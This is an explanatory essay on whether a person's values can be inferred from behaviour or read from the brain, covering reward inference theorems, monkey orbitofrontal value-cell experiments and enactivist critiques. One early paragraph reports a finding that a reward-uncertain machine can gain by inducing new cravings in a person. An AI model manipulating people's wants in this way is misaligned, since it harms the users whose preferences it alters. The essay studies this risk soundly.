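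The gap between the best score and the one an agent gets is its *regret*, so the machine's regret in that last case is 2.6. If the machine can't distinguish the ordinary reading from its reverse, every policy risks a large regret. Copying the guest, for example, has a regret of 0.8 on the ordinary reading and 1.8 on the reversed one. The two regrets add up to 2.6 for any policy, because any gain on one reading is an equal loss on the other. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least 1.3 on one of the readings. In general, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about machines that receive corrupted reward signals.

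The choice of reading also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes the guest crave a cake she would otherwise have ignored. Perhaps she is rational and now wants cake, or perhaps her values are unchanged and the advertisement has overridden her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that gives both readings some probability can have an incentive to cause such cravings. If the new want is very easy to satisfy and satisfying it barely interferes with her old values, changing her can raise the machine's expected total reward.

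### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Scientists usually rely on that preference to exclude explanations that look contrived, as these pairs do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the guest's full policy is a million bits long. Any pair that fits her behaviour can be turned into a program for that policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which might take 20 bits. So no such pair can be shorter than 999,980 bits. The indifferent pair consists of the million-bit program, an instruction to ignore the rewards, and a reward function of zero. The last two add perhaps 50 bits, so the pair is within 70 bits of the shortest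 length possible. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are about as short.

That doesn't show that the ordinary pair is longer. The guest's behaviour comes from a brain, and the shortest program for that behaviour may work by representing what she wants and how she plans. Then the ordinary pair could be the shortest of all, and the degenerate pairs, which contain the whole policy, would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that the ordinary pair is much longer than necessary, which they only conjecture.

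One of their arguments for the conjecture is that a realistic planner must contain a lot of detail about biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. But the policy contains all of those prices too, so this shows only that the planner and the policy are both long. Their better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 experiments on a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two people know everything the guest would do and still disagree about which of her actions are mistakes, at least one of them seems to be adding something that her policy doesn't contain. If so, the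 conjecture is plausible, though nobody has proved it.

Reversing the signs raises a separate difficulty, because the ordinary pair and its reverse differ in length by only a few bits, and which one is shorter depends on the programming language. Engineers who design control systems often write penalties to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, and a language built around minimising could make the reversed pair shorter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a version that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times likelier.

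Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their argument depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the ordinary pair is the single symbol 0 and every alternative is enormously long. Switching languages changes a program's length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take few instructions. A reviewer of the draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that the constant might be large, in which case the degenerate pairs would only be among a vast number of fairly short ones. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold. A language with a short word for "mistake" might well favour the ordinary reading, but anyone who chose it for that reason would already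 be assuming a view of what mistakes are.

Physicists can ignore a similar ambiguity. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, so an engineer could use either one. Two accounts of the guest's values can also make identical predictions, but a machine will treat her very differently depending on which one it acts on.

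### What the remedies assume

An observer needs a normative assumption to choose between the pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that facts about what *is* don't imply what *ought* to be. The comparison is a little loose, since what the guest values is presumably a fact about her, but anyone who calls the late slice a mistake is judging her behaviour against some standard.

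The most common assumption is that people are nearly rational, so what someone does most often is what she values most. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that the assumption of noisy rationality identifies the best actions only if the person takes them more often than any others. The guest takes the late slice every time, so we would infer from this assumption that she wants it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point more generally. If the model of how someone decides is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined, but it may not be hers.

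It is less clear how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Schwarzer and colleagues report a 2023 result that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering a car, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. If some reward function close to the true one explains the behaviour exactly, what the program learns transfers to new environments about as well as that nearby function does. The two results are compatible because the first starts from a small error about behaviour and the second from a small error about rewards. Using the second result requires assuming that a person's mistakes are equivalent to a small change in her values, which is not true of the guest's late slice.

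People also learn what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before finding that she likes thrillers most. If an observer assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, they can predict her best option well by guessing whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes the other genres, because always picking thrillers doesn't show whether comedies bore her a little or a lot. If she is noisily rational and her estimates of her own rewards become accurate, her occasional choices of other genres reveal how much she likes them too. Both versions assume that she ends up choosing what she values, which isn't true of someone who settles into a habit she wishes she didn't have.

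Economists often assume they know the reward for one action, called an *anchor action*. For example, one study of people reading serialised fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if an anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Economists also commonly assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Behaviour alone may not show whether this is true either, since *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from what it does.

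One can model particular biases instead of assuming near-rationality, as Evans and colleagues did with their simulated walker. Their program can attribute the stop at the donut store to temptation only because they had decided that steep discounting of the future belongs in the planner. Someone who prizes spontaneity might put it in the reward function. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the effect of such decisions with a man who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Two models can both predict his behaviour perfectly but classify different parts of it as mistakes. In one, drinking the coffee is a mistake, because he would rather wake up without it. In the other, avoiding heroin is the mistake, because if he tried it he would be happy and want more.

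A third approach is to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues did this in 2019 with examples of behaviour for which they already knew the rewards. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Shah's team trained a network to predict behaviour from rewards, then searched for the rewards that best explained new behaviour. In another version, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, the planner starts as noisily rational and adapts to fit what a biased agent does. That version assumes that people's real planners are close to rational ones.

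Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The network scored close to the maximum on a test from Shah and colleagues' work, and it also inferred rewards in robotics tasks from very poor demonstrations. The method needs no theory of human bias, but somebody must supply the correct rewards for the training examples. An experimenter can do that by paying people to win a game. To apply the results to the guest, the experimenter must assume that winning was all she wanted from the game, and that she makes the same kinds of mistakes at parties as she did when playing.

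One can also assume the reward is known and infer everything else from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers care only about winning the game, and inferred their beliefs about where to serve. That assumption is reasonable in tennis because the rules define winning, but it is harder to justify for something like a party, which has no such rules.

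Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn values in the broad sense. They start with a list of named values, then infer what each means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested the method in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The method assumes that values are the main guide to what agents do, and that agents add them up with fixed weights. Sacred values are hard to fit into such a sum. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more broadly that treating human values as a utility function is already a normative commitment. Behaviour alone can't settle whether people weigh their values this way. If someone refuses every offer to trade away her honesty, a defender of fixed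 weights could still blame the refusal on her planner.

People judge each other's mistakes without any of this machinery, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share normative assumptions. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong attributes these assumptions to empathy, which leads people to interpret others as creatures like themselves. He suggests giving machines the same way of interpreting people. This would probably rule out the reading that the guest hates everything she chooses, since hardly anyone would accept it. It would help less with the late slice, which some people would call a lapse and others a treat. It also assumes that a judgement is correct if most people share it, but whole societies have been wrong about what some of their members wanted.

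### Are the values hidden or absent?

Armstrong goes further and argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation that someone else adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the person. A superintelligent machine might predict everyone perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, and he says it would not be wrong.

The theorem rules out separability in identification when behaviour is the only evidence, but it leaves open separability in mechanism. It doesn't show that people lack a separate part that holds their values, because it applies equally to Evans and colleagues' walker, whose utility function anyone could find by opening the program's file. It doesn't show that people have such a part either, because a program that looked up each action in a long table would behave exactly like the walker without containing a utility function.

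A commenter called Veedrac objected to Armstrong's conclusion by comparing preferences to temperature. Higher numbers on a temperature scale can mean hotter or colder, but some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac argued, anyone who denied that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony would be factually wrong. This seems right about agony, because a feeling makes the claim true. It is less convincing about the late slice, which the guest may both enjoy and regret.

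If the facts that settle what a person values lie inside that person, we would have to look there, because the same behaviour can fit opposite motives. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think the cards make her likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the tens because he seems confident. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards for the same call. An observer might tell them apart by watching her other games, but only by making assumptions about how sensibly she plays.

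If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But the researcher could infer her values from the code only if the variable named "chance of winning" stood for her chance of winning. A programmer can choose names that make this clear, but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. A researcher who looks for values there therefore needs a normative assumption too, about what makes a pattern of activity something the person wants and not something she fears or merely expects.

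## Does the brain hold values in a form that could be read out?

Neuroscientists who look for values in the brain usually study simple choices. For example, a thirsty monkey chooses between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice by looking towards the one it wants. If it picks each about half the time, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey on that day. Researchers can then express the value of every offer in drops of apple juice and search for neurons whose firing tracks that value. If the brain compares different goods on a single scale like this, someone who could record the right neurons might be able to read out part of what a person values.

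### Neurons that follow a monkey's taste in juice

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported neurons of this sort in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds. *Offer value* cells respond to the value of one juice on offer, grape for some cells and apple for others. *Chosen value* cells respond to the value of whichever juice the monkey picks. *Taste* cells respond only to which juice it picks. The firing did not depend on whether the grape juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to look to get it, so the cells were not simply preparing an eye movement.

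In later experiments, the firing of neurons in the same region also varied with how long a monkey would have to wait for juice, how likely it was to get any, and how hard it would have to work. In one experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the firing matched the trade they were willing to make.

Brain imaging suggests something similar in people. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, points to two regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, where activity rises with the expected value of what someone is offered. This happens with food, money, attractive faces, social gains and even moral outcomes, and the activity helps predict how people will trade one for another. But a scanner measures blood flow through areas that contain a great many neurons, so two goods can activate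 the same area without activating any of the same neurons.

The human and monkey results also don't match exactly. In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) scanned 20 volunteers as they chose between two tones, two coloured patterns, or a tone and a pattern, each of which sometimes earned them money. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one signal tracked the value of both tones and patterns. In the orbitofrontal cortex, separate patches tracked the value of each, and these orbitofrontal signals disappeared when the volunteers were simply told what to pick. The best candidate for a common scale in people therefore lies closer to the midline of the brain than the cells that track the value of juice in monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this mismatch puzzling. It may come from differences in anatomy,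 the monkeys' long training, or the poor signal that scanners get from the orbitofrontal cortex.

### Changing a choice with an electric current

A signal can track value without affecting choice, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without controlling it. To find out whether the juice cells affect choice, researchers had to change the cells' activity and see whether the choices changed too.

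Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), did this with three monkeys. Grape cells and apple cells lie mixed together, so a current cannot stimulate one kind without the other. In one experiment the researchers therefore showed two monkeys the offers one after the other, for half a second each. In 29 sessions they applied a strong current, of at least 100 microamps, during the first offer, and the monkeys chose the second more often. In 25 other sessions they applied it during the second offer, and the monkeys chose the first more often. The current seems to have disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen. Applying it during the second offer also made the monkeys' choices less consistent when the same pair of offers was repeated. The monkeys could compare the juices only once they had seen both, so the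 researchers concluded that the current had disrupted the comparison too.

The other experiment used a weaker current of 50 microamps and showed both offers on the screen at once. It relied on *range adaptation*, which means that each of these neurons spreads its firing over whatever range of values a session contains. Suppose the grape offers run from 0 to 4 units of value, the apple offers run from 0 to 10, and both kinds of cell fire between 0 and 20 times a second. Each unit of value then adds 5 spikes a second in a grape cell but only 2 in an apple cell. A current that adds 2 spikes a second to every cell should therefore make the grape juice seem 0.4 units better and the apple juice 1 unit better, so the monkey should choose apple, the juice with the wider range, more often.

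As predicted, over 97 sessions with two monkeys, the current shifted choices toward the juice with the wider range, and the shift was larger when the two ranges differed more. The monkeys also chose faster, as they normally do when the juice they pick is worth more to them. These results are the best evidence that a graded value signal helps to produce a choice. If the cells had registered only which juice was on offer, a few extra spikes would not be expected to favour the juice with the wider range.

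Weak currents can disrupt choices as well as raise values. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), from the same laboratory, reports that currents of only 5 to 15 microamps during the second offer made choices less consistent without favouring either juice. The same currents had no such effect during the first offer. The researchers take this as evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex compares values as well as holding them. They had been unable to conclude this from the strong current, which might have spread into nearby nerve fibres and disturbed other regions.

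Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex has given conflicting results in rodents. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues trained six rats to choose between different numbers of flavoured pellets, then used light to silence the middle part of the region during the choices. The exchange rate between flavours moved by about 0.3%, well below the change of about 10% that the test could have detected. Silencing the same area did disrupt another task in the same rats, so the method was working. The group had already silenced the outer part and found no effect there either. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, including Padoa-Schioppa, found that silencing the outer part in mice made their preferences between juices erratic.

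Gardner and colleagues suspect that several overlapping circuits support such choices. If so, it might still be possible to read a value from the orbitofrontal cortex, but the brain could make a choice without that region, and readings from the other circuits might differ.

### Are the cells following value or something else?

The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that the search for values in the brain might rest on a mistake. They define value strictly, as a number on a common scale that an option has in its own right. They accept that the brain can probably compute such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does. Someone choosing between an orange and a car will take the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has somewhere to go, and she needn't assign a number to either.

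One of their objections is that the supposed value signals often depend on what else is available. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Their firing seems to reflect which option the monkey prefers rather than how much it values each one. If so, the monkey has already compared the options by the time these neurons fire, so the comparison can't be based on their activity.

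Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found the opposite in 2008. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) illustrates their result with a restaurant menu, where the neurons respond to steak in the same way whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. A diner whose value for steak changed with the alternative could have circular preferences, choosing lobster over steak, steak over salmon and salmon over lobster. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute the 1999 result to range adaptation. When the rewards on offer change, the cells rescale their responses over a number of trials, and a reward near the bottom of the old range may be near the top of the new one.

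Both patterns may well coexist. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* describes recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients, who stated in an auction how much they valued various snacks. Activity rose with the value of the snack at some sites in the orbitofrontal cortex, while at others it also depended on the value of snacks the patient had seen earlier. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found that once a monkey had seen the second of two options, many neurons tracked the difference between the two values. That difference is enough for choosing, but the individual values can't be read out from it alone, since a difference of 2 could mean 10 against 8 or 3 against 1.

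Even if range adaptation answers the objection, it makes values harder to read from the brain. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, changing the range of offers changes how the cells fire but not the monkey's preferences, so some later stage must correct for the rescaling. A researcher would have to make the same correction, which requires knowing the range to which the cells have adapted.

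Hayden and Niv also list things that vary with value and could drive the same neurons. A better juice attracts more attention, excites the monkey more and makes it move more vigorously. A cell might also encode which juice is on offer and only appear to track its value. If a cell responded to three juices with three different, arbitrary strengths, its responses would match the order of value one time in six by chance, and the reverse order equally often. Some orbitofrontal cells fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to value, which is roughly what one would expect if they encoded which juice was on offer.

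This last objection is strongest against experiments with only a few fixed rewards. It is weaker against the juice experiments, in which the amounts varied and the activity of offer value cells followed the amount. It also does little to explain Ballesta and colleagues' result with the 50-microamp current. Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a monkey can attend to something without showing it.

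### Choosing without looking up a value

Even if some choices use a value signal, a brain could learn to choose well without keeping a record of what its options are worth. Hayden and Niv illustrate this with the *actor-critic* method from machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward a situation will bring, and the actor stores a tendency to take each action. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse.

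Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies to choose them may settle at 0, 0, 1 and 0. Always taking the third action is as good a policy as any. But the fourth action is equally good, and its tendency is 0, the same as that of the first action, which is the worst. Someone who read these numbers as values would conclude that the animal valued one drop as much as three.

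People sometimes choose as though they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. Later they had to choose between the worse of the rewarding pair and the better of the punishing pair. They tended to pick the punishing option, apparently because they were used to picking it. Or they may have learned a value for each option, but only relative to its pair. In either case, someone reading their brains would not find a single scale covering all four options.

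Sripada replies that the actor did use a common currency, but earlier, while it was learning. Each adjustment depended on a single quantity of reward, in which food could be weighed against safety or other needs. The method only avoids consulting that quantity at the moment of decision. He seems to be right about this, and it weakens the claim that such learning doesn't use value. He also argues, less persuasively, that the finished policy carries information about value because it specifies which actions bring the most. Any behaviour carries that information for someone who already knows that it is optimal, and nobody can assume this about people.

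Whether a value can be read out of a brain depends a good deal on when the brain carries a reward signal for it. If the birthday guest learned as a child to leave the last slice, approval and disapproval may have shaped the habit through a signal that the right electrodes could have recorded. Thirty years later, only the habit may remain. Reading it out would show that she leaves the slice, which her host could see anyway, but not what leaving it was once worth to her.

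Sripada takes a similar approach to disagreements between systems in the brain. Suppose one system, which plans ahead, rates option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a system of learned habits selects B without rating either. The two outputs have no common unit, so Sripada suggests that the brain compares the systems by how accurate each has been, how fast it is and how much effort it takes. In experiments he cites by Wouter Kool and colleagues, people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only where planning improved their results. This fits a calculation of whether planning is worth the effort better than a simple rule of trying harder for bigger prizes. A number of this kind measures how far a person relies on her habits, not what she cares about.

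Sripada concedes more about shortcuts. He accepts that people can choose without working out what each option is worth overall. Someone looking for a flat, for example, may compare rents, take the cheaper one if the gap is large, and look at the next feature only if it isn't. But he argues that people still use value to decide which shortcut to adopt, since they seem to learn which ones serve them well in which situations. He also thinks a currency is compatible with choices that shift when an irrelevant option appears, because wandering attention and noise can affect how the brain puts a value together.

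The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain sometimes computes values, and Sripada accepts that it often chooses without computing them for the options in front of it. They disagree largely about which case is typical, and Sripada himself calls the evidence contested. The idea of a common currency survives as an account of some deliberate choices between goods and of much learning, but not as a claim that every preference has a number behind it that could be read out.

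### Can anyone tell a value from a preference?

Hayden and Niv's deepest objection would apply even to a perfect recording. If researchers found neurons that followed an animal's preferences exactly, they still couldn't tell whether these cells carried the value of the options or only the animal's inclination to choose them. The two can apparently differ, since training people to pay attention to a snack can make them choose it more often, which shouldn't change what the snack is worth. The activity of a true value cell would not change with such training. But to recognise one, the researchers would need to know what the snack is worth apart from anyone's preference for it, and they have no way to measure that. Hayden and Niv call this the *neuroeconomic relativity problem*, because there is no fixed frame of reference from which to measure value.

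A cell that fires as the guest reaches for a late slice of cake could signal either what she wants or a lapse, so a researcher would still need a normative assumption to interpret the recording.

Hayden and Niv proposed a test that would strengthen the case for value. If one picture signals 0.05 ml of juice and another signals 0.10 ml, two of the smaller offers together should produce the same response as the larger one, even if the animal has never seen that combination before. A code for the identity of each picture would not be expected to add up in this way. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had run the test. Even if it succeeded, cells that add up amounts of one juice might be tracking the volume of liquid rather than its value. A harder version would combine a little grape juice with a little apple juice and check whether the response was the same as for a single offer the monkey liked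 equally well.

*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) reports a different test of whether neurons' activity behaves as a value should. The researchers recorded from the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, in two monkeys. The *continuity axiom* of economics holds that if someone ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst will be exactly as attractive to her as getting the middle one for certain.

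Suppose a monkey can choose between a sure 0.4 ml of juice and a gamble that pays either 0.6 ml or 0.05 ml. If it cared only about the average amount, it would be indifferent when the chance of winning the larger amount was about 64%. Both monkeys in this experiment liked risk, so they would have been indifferent at a lower chance, perhaps 55%. A neuron that encodes the monkey's own value for the juice should respond equally to the two offers at 55%, not at 64%.

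The researchers recorded 233 neurons while the monkeys were choosing, and 28 responded to both the size and the probability of the reward when the first option appeared. In 16 of those 28, the neuron's point of balance rose and fell with the monkey's own. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation, because the monkey's choices predict where each cell's responses should be equal. But these 16 cells were only about 7% of those recorded, and the points they matched came from the monkey's choices, so the relativity problem remains. The test also trades only the probability of juice against its quantity, so it does not show that juice shares a scale with company or safety.

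In a separate task, the monkeys saw the probability and size of a coming reward but made no choice. Only 10 of 156 neurons responded to both, while 66 responded to one or the other. The tasks differed in several ways, which weakens the comparison, but it suggests that these cells combine probability and size into a value mainly when there is a decision to make. If so, someone recording from them between decisions would find signals for probability or size more often than a combined value.

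### What brain damage takes away

Destroying an animal's orbitofrontal cortex doesn't quite erase its values, though it should if the values were stored there. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews experiments in which monkeys with damage there could still learn which objects brought food, and remembered what they had learned before. They had trouble when their wants changed. A healthy monkey that has eaten its fill of peanuts stops picking the object that brings peanuts, but monkeys with damage to the central part of the region tended to go on picking it.

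Some researchers now think the region keeps a map of the animal's situation, and that value is only one part of it. That would explain why monkeys with damage there struggle when the rules of a task change without warning. But this theory doesn't fit every result either. In one task, monkeys had to keep choosing one kind of picture and then switch to another, with nothing on the screen to show which stage they had reached. Monkeys with extensive damage did as well as healthy ones. Barack describes the debate between the two theories as still open, and some researchers have begun to combine them.

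In people, researchers have asked whether brain damage leaves any consistent preferences. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a 2011 study by Nathalie Camille and colleagues, in which patients with orbitofrontal damage chose between foods. The patients chose A over B, B over C and then C over A more often than healthy people did. Someone with fixed values would choose this way only by mistake, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai concluded that the damage had disrupted the patients' ability to compute or compare values.

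Circles can also come from noise. Suppose someone likes A best and C least, and in any pair picks the one she likes better nine times out of ten. If she chooses once from each pair, she will produce a circle 9% of the time. If the damage makes her pick the better one only seven times out of ten, the figure rises to 21%, although her ranking hasn't changed. Researchers have to offer the same choices many times to tell the two explanations apart.

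For *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making* (2022), Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable had people choose repeatedly between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles. Participants with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes more often chose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the choices of every one of them fitted a consistent ranking that varied more from one occasion to the next. This reading is better supported than the idea that they had no ranking, because the choices were repeated, and a single round cannot distinguish a missing ranking from a noisy one. The result also counts against the idea that values are kept only in this part of the brain. The damage seems to make people's preferences harder to rely on, both for themselves and for anyone trying to read them.

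### From juice to loyalty

Padoa-Schioppa thinks the circuit that underlies choices between juices also underlies choices between investments, between election candidates, and probably between careers or people to marry, according to Bhandari (2020), *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*. Some imaging results offer some support for this view. In one study that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list, people made imaginary moral choices that weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex followed the value they placed on each option.

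Loyalty, however, isn't measured in numbers, as lives and chances are. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai say that any practical measure of subjective value needs a trade-off. For example, a researcher finds out what grape juice is worth to a monkey by raising the amount of apple juice offered instead until the monkey wavers. If a woman would not betray her friend for any sum, no offer makes her waver, so there is no measured value for a neuron's firing to match. Her preference also violates the continuity axiom, which assumes that nothing is infinitely better than anything else. Work on sacred values by Berns and colleagues suggests that the brain may handle such refusals more like rules than like prices.

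A defender of the common currency can answer that people take small risks even with friendships they call priceless. A woman might save €20 by taking a later train to such a friend's wedding, knowing that it could be delayed. An economist could work out a price for the friendship from that choice, but couldn't tell from the choice alone whether she had really put a price on the friendship or just thought a delay was unlikely.

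Even an accurate reading of the number would leave out most of what loyalty is. The activity of cells in her brain might show that helping her friend move house is worth more to her this morning than staying in bed, but not that she is going because he is her friend, or whether she would think it a betrayal to read his letters. The value of juice falls as a monkey drinks, whereas loyalty is a standard by which she judges options she has not yet met. The juice experiments measure what such judgements produce and reveal much less about where the standard comes from or what form it takes.

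People with dementia provide a different kind of evidence about values in this broad sense. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that someone with advanced dementia can no longer judge what makes her life as a whole good, and that others should therefore follow the wishes she formed when she was well. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replied that valuing something requires much less than a view of one's whole life. Someone who values honesty thinks it deserves her concern and would see it as a loss if she stopped caring about it, whereas someone who merely craves a cigarette might be glad to lose the craving.

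On that account, many people with Alzheimer's disease still have values. Jaworska discusses a man who dismissed the games at his day centre as a way of filling time, but was keen to help with a researcher's project, which he saw as serious scientific work. He could no longer have organised such a project himself, but Jaworska thinks other people can find ways for patients to act on values they can't put into practice alone.

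If she is right, a person's values can outlast much of their memory and ability to plan, which is some evidence that values and those abilities depend on separable mechanisms. The evidence comes from descriptions of particular patients, mostly not in the last stages of the disease, and it doesn't show that valuing can survive on its own. The helper also has to work out what the man values from what he says and does. He might care about science, or about being treated as a colleague, and a helper who guessed wrong would choose the wrong project for him.

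## Is there a distinct part of an organism that sets its values?

A child has to learn to leave the last slice of cake, and she cannot learn it unless something in her registers that one result is better than another. Even an infant practicing reaching for a toy must register that almost touching it was better than her last attempt, or she would not learn from the practice. If an inborn part of the brain does this, a child's most basic values have a location, and someone could in principle find and copy them.

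The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman thought that distinct parts of the brain set an organism's values. He called them *value systems*. In his theory, the brain strengthens the connections between neurons that took part in successful behaviour, much as natural selection favours successful animals. The value systems signal what counts as success. Rohde and Di Paolo, in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, give the example of a value system for reaching, which becomes active when the hand comes close to its target. It forms before birth but doesn't specify how to move, which is useful because arms differ in length and strength, and a fixed set of muscle commands would suit few of them.

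Edelman could point to groups of neurons in the brainstem and the limbic system that respond to important events and change connections in the cortex. The roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued that an independent robot also needs a value system, but noted that a very specific system makes behaviour inflexible, while a very general one gives learning too little guidance. Still, if brains contain value systems, then some values depend on mechanisms that can be separated from the rest of the mind.

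### The enactive objection

Enactivists, who tie the mind to the activity of staying alive, think it is a mistake to look for a distinct part of an organism that sets its values. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) define the value of a situation as how far it helps or threatens a process that sustains itself, is constantly at risk of stopping, and gives rise to a distinct individual. Their main example is metabolism, in which a cell continually rebuilds itself. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps the bacterium keep rebuilding itself, whether or not any part of the bacterium registers this.

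Di Paolo and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that no single mechanism determines what is good for an animal. If one did, a mutation could change it so that poison was good for the animal instead of food. Poison would then have positive value for the animal even while killing it, which they find absurd. A mutation could make poison good for the animal only by changing its body so that it thrived on poison, and then the poison would be food.

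Di Paolo and colleagues seem to be right about what is *good for* an animal, but animals also pursue things that do them no good. They mention a bacterium that swims towards saccharin as it would towards sugar. A mutant that swam towards poison would be making a worse mistake of the same kind, and a faulty module could be the cause. People also treat many harmful things as worth pursuing. So the thought experiment leaves open whether a module sets what an organism pursues.

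Another of their examples has the same limitation. A patient takes increasing doses of a drug until his body depends on it, and he would now die without a dose that would kill most people. A change in his whole body, rather than a new evaluation by a module, has reversed the drug's value for his metabolism, but he may still loathe the drug.

They also cite experiments from 1969 in which Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues turned camera images into patterns of touch on the skin, and blind people learned to perceive objects that way. No inborn mechanism could have been set up in advance to interpret those touches. A defender of value systems can reply that the inborn signal might register only whether an action succeeded, and that people could learn what the touches meant from that.

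Di Paolo and colleagues accept that particular structures may play a fundamental role in how an organism evaluates things, but they think it is a category mistake to say that the value is *in* those structures. They compare this to saying that a car's speed is in the accelerator pedal. Pressing the pedal changes the speed, but nobody could work out the speed from the pedal's position without also knowing the gear, the slope and the load. If brains are like this, someone might find a part that strongly affects what a person values and still be unable to work out her values from that part alone.

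### A signal that lost its meaning

Rohde and Di Paolo built a simulated robot to show how this could happen. It has two wheels and two light sensors, one facing left and one facing right. Each sensor registers only whether light is present, not how bright it is, so the robot can't directly sense how far away a lamp is. A small neural network controls the wheels and produces a separate signal, which at this stage has no effect on the robot's movements.

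The researchers did not design the network by hand. A program tested 30 networks at a time, kept the best third, and made altered copies of them for the next round. A network scored well if the robot approached a series of lamps and its signal rose and fell with its progress. The network that Rohde and Di Paolo analysed tracked the robot's distance from the lamp remarkably well, but followed a rule that seems to make no sense:

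| Which sensor detects light | Signal | What the robot is usually doing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, or only the right | About 0 | Looking for the lamp |
| Both | About 0.5 | Approaching it |
| Only the left | About 0.8 | Circling close to it |

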